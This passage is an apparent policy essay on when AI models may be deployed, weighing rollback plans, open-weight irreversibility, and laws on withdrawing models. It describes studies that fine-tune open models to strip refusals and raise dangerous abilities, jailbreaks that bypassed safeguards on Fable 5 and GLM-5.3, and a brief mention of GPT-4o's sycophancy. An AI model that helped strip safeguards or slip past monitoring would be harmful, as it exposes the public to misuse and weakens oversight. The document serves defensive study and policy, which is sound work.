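Now suppose that a single fault is a catastrophe, such as giving a terrorist working instructions for making a pathogen. The trial has a 98 percent chance of causing at least one such fault within four days. The developer could then withdraw the model to prevent another catastrophe, but that does not justify allowing the first. Rollback should therefore not count in favour of deployment here, and the prevention claim has to be strong enough by itself.

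A trial can't supply that proof either. To show with 95 percent confidence that a fault occurs less than once per billion user-days, a trial with 100,000 users would have to run for about 82 years without the fault occurring. Evidence about faults this rare and serious has to come from deliberate attempts to cause them in a laboratory.

The same model can make billing errors and provide information about pathogens. Being able to roll it back should reduce what a developer must prove before deployment only for the faults the developer can repair.

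### Evidence for a recovery claim

A written plan is weak evidence that a developer can recover. The table lists what a reviewer could ask for instead.

| Evidence | What to ask for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection sensitivity | The share of planted faults that the monitors caught, including unfamiliar kinds | Tests on known incidents overstate how well the monitors work |
| Timed drills | The time from planting a fault until the last user loses access | Staff who expect a drill react faster |
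| An earlier version | Test results showing that it lacks the fault and can serve everyone | The older model may have the same fault |
| Coverage of partners | The withdrawal time of the slowest partner | A fast result on the developer's own service says little about the others |
| Authority to withdraw | The name of someone on duty at all hours who can act alone | That person may feel unable to act without asking a superior |
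| Triggers | Thresholds and responses, written down before launch | A developer can avoid reaching a threshold by measuring less |

O'Brien and colleagues say the response plan should establish who takes over when senior people are unavailable, and operators should train for unforeseen faults as well as likely ones. If a fault causes immediate damage, they say the response should be automatic, as when a nuclear reactor shuts itself down after an abnormal reading. Clymer and colleagues also recommend practising the response before launch.

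Detection sensitivity means little without the number of false alarms. In the full launch above, a monitor that wrongly flagged one user-day in 10,000 would produce 1,000 false alarms a day, compared with 100 real faults. Staff who have to check that many alerts may start to dismiss them, which O'Brien and colleagues call alert fatigue.

Developers and outside evaluators have published some of this evidence, including OpenAI's alert target and replays of incidents through new monitors, but much of it concerns research systems or past incidents.

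A reviewer couldn't calculate from these figures how long OpenAI would take to notice a new kind of fault in ChatGPT and withdraw the model from every customer and partner. The best measurement for a hosted product is still the 2025 rollback of GPT-4o, which took OpenAI roughly 24 hours, but this covers only the last part of the recovery time. A company that wants to launch with less testing should be willing to run the drill and publish the result.

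### Would a rollback plan make developers careless?

People often take more risks when they expect protection from the consequences, which economists call moral hazard. A developer that can point to a rollback plan may spend less on testing. In the formula, halving the recovery time reduces harm from faults as much as halving the fault rate, and faster recovery is much easier to promise. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that good safety engineering prioritizes designing out hazards over responding to accidents.

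The reviewer should give credit only for recovery times that the developer has measured. The reviewer should also set a minimum amount of testing for any fault that could cause serious residual harm, and no recovery time, however short, should reduce that minimum.

The developer may also decide not to use the plan when it is needed. Withdrawing a model costs money and embarrasses the company. A competitor may keep a similarly faulty model online and take the customers. Users may object, as they did when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which it restored within days.

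Triggers that the developer commits to beforehand would help. A company might promise to return everyone to the previous model the same day if it confirms three cases of a particular fault within a week. Staff then don't have to persuade the sales department during an emergency. But triggers work only for faults that somebody anticipated. Few people would have written one for sycophancy before April 2025, so someone also needs the power to withdraw a model on judgement alone.

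The reviewer could also make permission expire. A trial might end after 30 days unless the developer shows what its monitors found and gets a renewal. If no one acts, the model goes offline. This works best early on, because a reviewer deciding on a model with 100 million users will face the same pressure as the company to keep it running. The first permissions should therefore be short and cover few users.

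Finally, an outside authority could order a withdrawal. It wouldn't lose revenue, but it could still make mistakes. The US government got Claude Fable 5 offline within hours of its formal order in June 2026, yet it never published a test result that justified the order. An outside body with this power should have to say what it found and what would change its mind.

None of these remedies is foolproof, and they work better together. A developer with measured recovery times, fixed triggers and a permission that expires has a reasonable claim to a lighter gate for repairable faults, while one with only a written plan has hardly any.

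### When a suspended model comes back

Suspending a model should require little evidence, because a fault can do more harm while the developer waits for proof. Restoring the model should require more, because if the fault was real, at least one part of the original safety case was wrong. The developer should have to find out which part before the model returns. OpenAI's hasty restart of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026 shows why.

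Medicine has a procedure for deciding whether to restart a paused trial. O'Brien and colleagues describe how it worked when companies paused COVID-19 vaccine and drug trials because a participant had fallen ill. An independent safety board investigates and recommends that the trial restart, stay stopped, or restart slowly with more testing. Regulators then accept the recommendation or ask for more information. AstraZeneca had to satisfy regulators in five countries before it could resume one of its trials. The process can be cumbersome, and the case was controversial, but the company couldn't restart the trial just because its own explanation satisfied it.

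A developer that wants to restore a model should have to explain the fault and show that the fix also works on variations of it. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time, which is strong evidence that it stops that technique but weaker evidence that it would stop others. The developer should also replace the recovery times in its safety case with the ones it achieved. If it promised to act within an hour but took a day, it should assume a day when setting the gate for the restored model.

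After a rollback, the developer can redeploy the fixed model in another small trial, but a short trial proves little. Suppose the fault occurred once per 100,000 user-days before the fix. Three days without a fault among 100,000 users would be reasonable evidence that the fix had some effect. To show that the fault had become ten times rarer, the developer would need 30 fault-free days with the same number of users.

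After a false alarm, the developer should have to show only that the trigger misfired, and the reviewer should correct the trigger. Otherwise, companies will learn to set their triggers so high that they never go off.

### What has to be true when there is no rollback

If a developer publishes the weights, the recovery time in the formula becomes the whole period during which people keep using the model, and nobody can count the users. If 100,000 people used a published model for two years, the fault in the earlier example would occur 730 times, compared with 400 times in the hosted launch to 10 million users.

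A popular model may have far more users than that. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people were downloading OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

Because the developer can't take the weights back, Tse and colleagues recommend a lower danger threshold for open models. A reviewer can assess a hosted model as the provider runs it, with monitoring and filters, but should assess an open model by the most that a well-resourced user could get out of it. An open model may therefore be unacceptable because of an ability that would be acceptable in a hosted one. Z.ai, which helped write their framework, has an interest in how strict the rules are because it publishes open models, but the recommendation would make its own releases harder to justify.

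The evidence also has to cover every kind of user, including people who download a version whose safeguards someone else has removed. Tse and colleagues would allow a full release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and such versions.

The developer also has to allow for tools that don't exist yet. A published model may later run inside software that searches the web better or coordinates many copies of the model. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever a model gets new tools, but after publication a bad result would come too late for the developer to withdraw the model. The tests before publication therefore need a safety margin, and nobody knows how large it should be.

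A safety case for published weights therefore has to rest mainly on showing that the model would be unable to do the damage even after someone had tried hard to change it.

### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most detailed example of such a test. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b to be as harmful as they could make it. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

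They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to find mistakes that another OpenAI model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles, with a command line and web access.

The biology training had a substantial effect, partly because the model stopped refusing. But the altered model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols, and it scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on all but one of the in-house biology tests. The hacking training had little effect. The altered model couldn't complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and neither could o3. The altered model's main problems were general, such as poor time management and stopping too early.

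OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company had decided to answer: whether attackers could train the model to reach OpenAI's "High" danger threshold in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. An internal advisory group concluded that the altered model did not reach the threshold. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well.

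The study's limits could bias its results in either direction. Wallace and colleagues didn't give rival open models the same harmful training, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models already were. But a determined attacker might do better than they did, because their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and they didn't try adding back the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out. The results show what was possible with the tools of August 2025, and the weights will still be available when the tools improve.

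Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that, as far as they knew, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported running such tests before release.

### What outside auditors need

OpenAI ran this test on its own product. An outside auditor could repeat it only with full access to the model's weights and internal workings. An auditor who can only send prompts learns how the model behaves now, but not how it will behave after an attacker changes it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* judges full-access audits and control of the training data to be the two most important techniques for open models.

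Even a full-access audit can't rule out every attack. Attackers can retrain a model, merge it with another, remove parts of it or compress it, and a defence against one method may fail against another. If auditors can't make a model dangerous, they have shown that it is hard to do with their skills and budget. The audit report should therefore state the auditors' skills and budget, so a reviewer can compare them with those of a likely attacker.

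Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) show in *TamperBench* how much the results of attack testing depend on the testers' effort. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights, trying 40 settings for each attack on each model. They found at least one highly effective attack on every model, including five that other researchers had reinforced against tampering. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 after its worst attack while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a general test. The scale measures how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests, so a high score doesn't prove that the answers would work.

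Larger models seem to have the same weakness. Anthropic weakened the refusals of GLM-5.3, a model from its competitor Z.ai, and found that the model still performed most of its normal tasks, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

### Can developers build safeguards into the weights?

Tamper resistance is the degree to which a model's safeguards survive deliberate attempts to change it. Researchers usually measure it by how much extra training an attacker needs to undo them. Casper and colleagues report that developers of new defences often claim resistance to thousands of training steps or more, but that the best defences withstand only several hundred when other researchers attack them. Even several thousand steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

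Most of these defences try to suppress something the model has already learned, whereas filtering the training data keeps the model from learning it. The UK AI Security Institute says its study with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found that filtering could be more than ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the study's models, with 6.9 billion weights, still resisted retraining after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats.

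OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered out harmful biology material and cut several biology datasets by about half, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works best for removing whole scientific fields and less well for niche topics. Filtering may be especially hard to use against hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

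Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to improve on filtering in models of up to about a billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After removing the most medical fifth of the training text, they interrupted training every 50 steps and adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need to make the model predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one.

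| Method, largest model | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then suppressing knowledge after training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing knowledge during training | 2.09 million |

Undoing the new method therefore took about 20 times as much retraining as undoing filtering alone. The method caused little loss of general ability, and its advantage grew with model size. But 2 million tokens is only about as much text as 16 novels, or roughly 0.01% of the model's original training data. An attacker with the right documents could retrain the model on that much text very quickly.

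The two studies measured different things, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in the biological study, though they look much worse for filtering. Predicting medical prose as well as another model is much easier than answering hard questions about biological threats. Neither number is a sound basis for a safety margin for a model hundreds of times larger.

Other kinds of model have the same problem. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that other researchers later improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities by training it on the missing genomes. They had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much protection the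 filtering had given.

A user can also give the model information that was filtered out of its training data. Casper and colleagues report that a model trained without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or scientific paper. A hosting company could monitor for such requests, but nobody can do so for a downloaded model. Tests of an open model should therefore include search tools and supplied documents, or they will make filtering look more effective than it is.

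Filtering is still worth doing. The method in the biological study used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training, although it discarded many harmless documents. Filtering makes misuse harder for people who lack the right material or don't know what to look for. On present evidence, it can support a prevention claim for a moderately capable model, but not for one that would be catastrophic if misused.

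### Why a hosted trial can't replace these tests

Offering the model as a hosted service before publishing its weights is a poor substitute for this work, because the trial tests the model together with the provider's filters, account bans and monitoring, none of which come with the download. Serious attackers also have good reason to wait if they know the weights will soon be public, since they can then work unobserved.

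The developer can make the trial more informative by letting customers retrain the hosted model. Casper and colleagues point out that the developer would usually not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse while it can still end access. The trial could also reveal accidental damage, since even retraining on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. But a customer with dangerous plans would still be revealing them to the company.

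Tse and colleagues, three of whom work for Z.ai, cite the company's staged release of GLM-5.3 as a good example and write that it released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. A month later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that simple techniques bypassed the published model's safeguards in most of Anthropic's simulated tests.

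## Do laws and company policies already tie gates to reversibility?

AI rules use reversibility in three ways. Most often, they treat a harm as more severe if nobody can put it right. Some newer laws and bills let a government order a model's withdrawal. The third and rarest use, which option value supports, is to require a stricter check before a release because the developer can't take it back. No major AI law in Europe or the United States clearly requires this, and American policy on testing models before release currently does the opposite.

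### Measuring how bad a harm is

The EU AI Act puts heavy duties on a list of high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Under Article 7, the European Commission can add uses to the list, and it must consider, among other things, whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible". Providers will have to show that a listed system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, so the criterion can lead to a gate. But it concerns whether the decision about the applicant can be reversed, not whether the provider can withdraw the software, so it would apply equally to a hosted screening tool and a downloadable one.

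Article 7 also stops the Commission from treating any outcome that harms people's health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. This caution leaves the criterion with little effect, because a use that threatened none of those things couldn't go on the list anyway.

The Act also uses the word in its definition of a serious incident, which the provider of a high-risk system has to report. The definition in *Article 3*, as the European Commission publishes it, includes "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. If an AI system blacked out a city and engineers restored power by morning, the disruption would be serious but probably not irreversible. The provider would still have to report it if the blackout had led to a death or serious property damage.

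The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must look for risks beyond a fixed list. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, a law firm's summary, the factors they consider include whether the damage is "difficult or impossible to reverse" and whether the risk could develop faster than anyone can respond. These roughly match residual harm and recovery time, which determine whether a rollback is useful. Developers use these factors to choose which risks to study, though, and don't get a lighter gate for being able to recover quickly.

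The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has five criteria for choosing which dangerous abilities to track, and one is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". Meta had used the same phrase in its own framework two months earlier.

All of this helps a regulator or company decide where to look first. It can also justify a very strict gate, since the harm from a working pathogen recipe is irremediable whether the recipe came from a hosted model or a downloaded one. For the same reason, it doesn't justify treating hosted and downloadable models differently.

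### Powers to order a withdrawal

Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission may request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. It has been able to enforce this article since August 2, 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

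Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls withdrawal and recall the most extreme measures available. The Commission can talk to the provider first, and if the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. The provider of a hosted model could withdraw it by shutting off access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

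The Act is harder to apply to published weights. It defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so applying the definitions to a bare model takes some interpretation. Withdrawal means keeping a system off the market. Recall means "any measure aiming to achieve" the return of a system that deployers already have, or to take it out of service or disable it. On that wording, a recall doesn't have to succeed. If the Commission told Mistral to recall an open-weight model, the company could arguably comply by deleting its download page, asking platforms to remove their copies and writing to its customers, even if the model kept running on machines Mistral didn't know about.

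The definition also leaves out hobbyists, because the Act doesn't count a person who uses AI for private, non-professional purposes as a deployer. Article 93 covers requests to providers, so the Commission couldn't use it to deal with a volunteer who had put up a mirror.

The American counterpart, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is still a bill, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable danger that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

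The Secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, without first notifying the developer if the danger was too close to allow a warning. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. A model could therefore be offline for 135 days before the order needed renewal. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

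It is sensible to require little evidence to suspend a model and more to keep it suspended. Each suspension order must state what would end it and, where a fix is possible, describe the fix. The weakness is that if the Secretary does nothing, the order lapses and the developer can put the model back into use without having explained the fault to anyone.

The procedure would also be the only one that federal officials, including the president, could use against a model on these grounds. They could no longer use export controls, as they did in June, against what they believed was an imminent catastrophe.

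The FRONTIER Act goes further than the EU's rules in dealing with copies. An order would normally also cover any version made by changing the model's weights, whether by further training, compression or merging with another model. It would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, if their development began after the order. On paper, an order against a family like Alibaba's Qwen could cover all 113,000 variations.

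But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of it and acted together with them. A stranger running a downloaded copy of the suspended model in another country would not be obliged to stop. The order would do more to control the developer's own successor models, and so to prevent one model from passing its faults to the next.

It isn't clear when or whether any of this will become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the bill went to two House committees on July 23. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill's lead sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined package in December. Democrats then won the House, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,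 2026) describes how, by December 1, his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reportedly rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January has to start again.

A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require the largest developers to keep the technical means to contain or shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*. The Department of Homeland Security could also order a shutdown in an emergency, including a loss of control. The requirement to keep a working off switch comes closer to requiring evidence for a recovery claim, because a developer without one would be breaking the law even if nothing had gone wrong.

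A duty like that is a problem for open weights, as California's legislators found in 2024. Their bill, SB 1047, would have required a developer, before training a very large model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Open-source developers objected that they couldn't shut down other people's copies. The legislature limited the duty to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

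The limit was reasonable, because nobody can comply with an impossible duty. But under it, a developer that hosted its model would have had to keep a working off switch for as long as the model ran, while one that published its weights would have escaped that duty for every copy it no longer controlled. The shutdown clause therefore put a lighter duty on the less reversible choice, and only another requirement, such as a stricter check before publication, could have made up for that.

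| Power | Status | Who must act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Enforceable since August 2026 | The model's provider | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | House bill, not passed | The developer, and those knowingly acting with it | $10 million per violation per day |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill, introduced July 2026 | The largest developers | $20 million per day for ignoring a shutdown order |
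| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | The developer, for copies it controlled | Never took effect |

The figures for the Kill Switch Act come from Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), which also reports that a company could pay up to $2 million a day just for not having the switch.

### A customer that forbids withdrawal

In June 2026, the US government had Fable 5 taken offline. The same month, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the national security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that their people depend on for missions, unless the government knows and approves.

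The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* connects this to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred its model from use in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. After arguing with a supplier over who controls a deployed system, the government understandably cares about who can switch one off.

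There is also a safety argument for it, because a model that stops working in the middle of a rescue operation could get people killed. SB 1047 would have addressed a similar risk by requiring developers to take into account any disruption to critical infrastructure when carrying out a shutdown.

Still, the clause removes part of what makes hosted deployment reversible. If a developer discovers a dangerous fault in its model, it can no longer return every user to the previous version on its own. It has to find an official who can approve the change for the government's systems, which adds to the time to decide. The vendor can still switch off a model that runs on its own machines, though it may be penalized under the contract for doing so. An agency that wanted certain access would ask for a copy on its own computers, and withdrawing the model would then be more like a recall for the developer.

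The agency can still turn the system off, but it should have its own recovery plan, with monitoring and a fallback. The developer shouldn't get credit at the gate for a rollback it has promised not to perform alone.

### Checks before the weights go out

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency that advises the US president, recommended that the government not restrict open weights for now. It thought there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It proposed to collect and evaluate evidence on the risks and be ready to act.

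This kept the government's options only partly open. It could still restrict future models after learning more, but it could do nothing about the models that developers published in the meantime.

American policy has since become friendlier to open weights. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order allowing the government to access certain models in the 30 days before their release. On August 4, the White House showed companies how the reviews would work. American open-weight models would be exempt, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the tests are for closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. It adds that companies submit these models voluntarily, although people familiar with the plan expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to have little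 choice. The White House had no plans to publish the framework (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

So the government wants to examine closed models, which their developers could switch off the same day, but has exempted open models, which nobody can switch off once they are published. One defence is that if the best open models are several months behind the best closed ones, officials who test the closed models will already have seen anything an open one can do. But they would have tested those models with the providers' safeguards in place, and the lag is an average that one good open release could eliminate. Xinhua reports that open models might face review later if their capabilities jump, but by the time a jump was obvious in a published model, it would be too late to review that model before release.

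The administration seems unlikely to change course soon. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* quotes a White House official in late November describing "strong support" for open weights as a long-standing policy. The reasons the article gives concern competition, both with China and between start-ups and the big closed developers, and have little to do with whether a release can be undone.

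The EU comes closer to a stricter check but does not impose one. The AI Act exempts developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence from some paperwork. That exemption ends when the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, and developers of open and closed models then have the same legal duties.

For those models, a developer that has signed the code of practice must judge the risks acceptable before going ahead, and if they aren't, reduce them first. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) mentions staged access as one accepted way to do so. The code's examples of staging include starting with vetted users and not publishing the weights at first. The code also asks for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking account of the developer's "release and distribution strategy". Taking that phrase seriously would mean far more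 testing before publishing a model's weights than before offering the model through hosted access. But the code leaves developers to draw that conclusion and never names irreversibility as the reason.

One clause of the code works in the other direction, requiring developers to protect a model's weights against theft only "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* also exempts them if the model is less capable than one anyone can already download. This exemption follows the logic of marginal risk, because guarding a weak model would waste money when thieves can get a better one free. It also means one company's decision to publish a model can permanently lower the security the code requires of others.

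Some people outside government have proposed rules that do tie the check to the release. Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, found in 2025 that developers had no common standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model. They proposed tiers of release in which developers could release a model more openly after rigorously assessing its risks and demonstrating its safety. One of their main reasons was that nobody can recall a published model, so their proposal uses irreversibility to justify a stricter gate.

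The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* instead proposes giving AI companies antitrust protection so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. The evaluation is a real gate, but customers would come to expect each release, as they did with Kimi K3, so the evaluator would need the power to delay a release past its scheduled date.

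### What the companies promise

Companies often revise their safety policies and can drop clauses when they do. None of the 2025 versions from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI explicitly sets a higher danger threshold for publishing a model's weights than for hosting the same model.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework came fairly close to tying a gate to reversibility. It lists releasing weights among the changes that can prompt a new review of an existing model, along with enabling fine-tuning and adding significant features. The FRONTIER Act has a very similar list. Under the bill, a developer that published the weights of a model it had been hosting might have to issue a new report on the model's risks, depending on criteria that the Commerce Department would write. Neither list guarantees more than another review. Both also group publishing weights with adding a feature, although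 a developer can remove a feature the next day and can't recall published weights.

Meta's February 2025 framework sets the same thresholds for all releases, but Meta has to judge whether the risks would stay within them under the kind of release it is planning. If it plans to publish the weights, it should therefore assume that people will modify the model, which makes the thresholds harder to meet.

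Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a safety case review before the external launch of a model that reaches a critical capability level, and extends these reviews to some large internal deployments. It has no separate threshold for Gemma, Google's family of open models, although Google acknowledged in its 2024 technical report on the first Gemma models that their release was irreversible.

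Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model, so it has had less need for a rule about releasing them. Its 2025 policy focused mainly on protecting weights from theft, with stronger security for more dangerous models. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that sufficiently capable open models could help people use public information to make biological weapons.

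A company's practice can be stricter than its written policy. OpenAI sells access to models that it treats as "High" risk, relying on filters, monitoring and account bans to make that acceptable. But it published the open model gpt-oss only after trying and failing to train it up to the "High" threshold. In effect, OpenAI held the open model to a stricter standard, although its framework sets the same standard for both kinds of release. It could drop this practice without changing its policy.

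### The EU's rule for modified organisms

European law has had a rule tying gates to reversibility since 1990, for genetically modified organisms. The current version, Directive 2001/18/EC, covers their deliberate release into the environment. Its preamble explains that living things can reproduce and cross borders, and that the effects of releasing them "may be irreversible".

Under the directive's step-by-step principle, a company gradually reduces the containment of an organism and increases the scale of its release, taking each step only if the results of the earlier ones indicate that it is safe to continue. A new crop goes from the laboratory or greenhouse to field trials, and then to the market. The company needs official consent for the trials and again for the sale, and must submit an environmental risk assessment each time. For a trial, it must also describe its emergency plans.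 Permission to sell lasts at most ten years, and the company must apply to renew it.

Much of this would suit AI. The company carries the burden of proof, each step can go ahead only if the evidence from the previous one supports it, and permission expires. The directive also requires field tests in the kinds of ecosystem that the organism could affect. The equivalent for open weights would be to test the model by having people try to modify it.

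Modified crops are least like open models in the areas where the directive is most useful. A field trial tests the same plant that farmers will later grow, on a small plot with a buffer around it, but a hosted trial doesn't test the changes that people can make to a model after downloading it. Thousands of people remove the refusals from open models, whereas hardly anyone buys modified maize to make it more dangerous. EU countries also have to keep registers of where farmers grow modified crops, so an official who wanted to destroy a crop would at least know where to find it.

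The directive also illustrates how a gate can block too much. In 2025 European farmers were growing only one genetically modified crop commercially, a type of insect-resistant maize. Political opposition had much to do with that, but a gate that lets almost nothing through is hard to distinguish from a ban, though some would call the result a success. A company that wanted to publish a modest language model would have good reason to fear that a similar gate would block it.

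There is also no AI equivalent of the small plot, because a developer can't publish model weights on a limited scale. The closest option is to share them with a few approved researchers, as Meta did with Llama in 2023, but those weights leaked after about a week.
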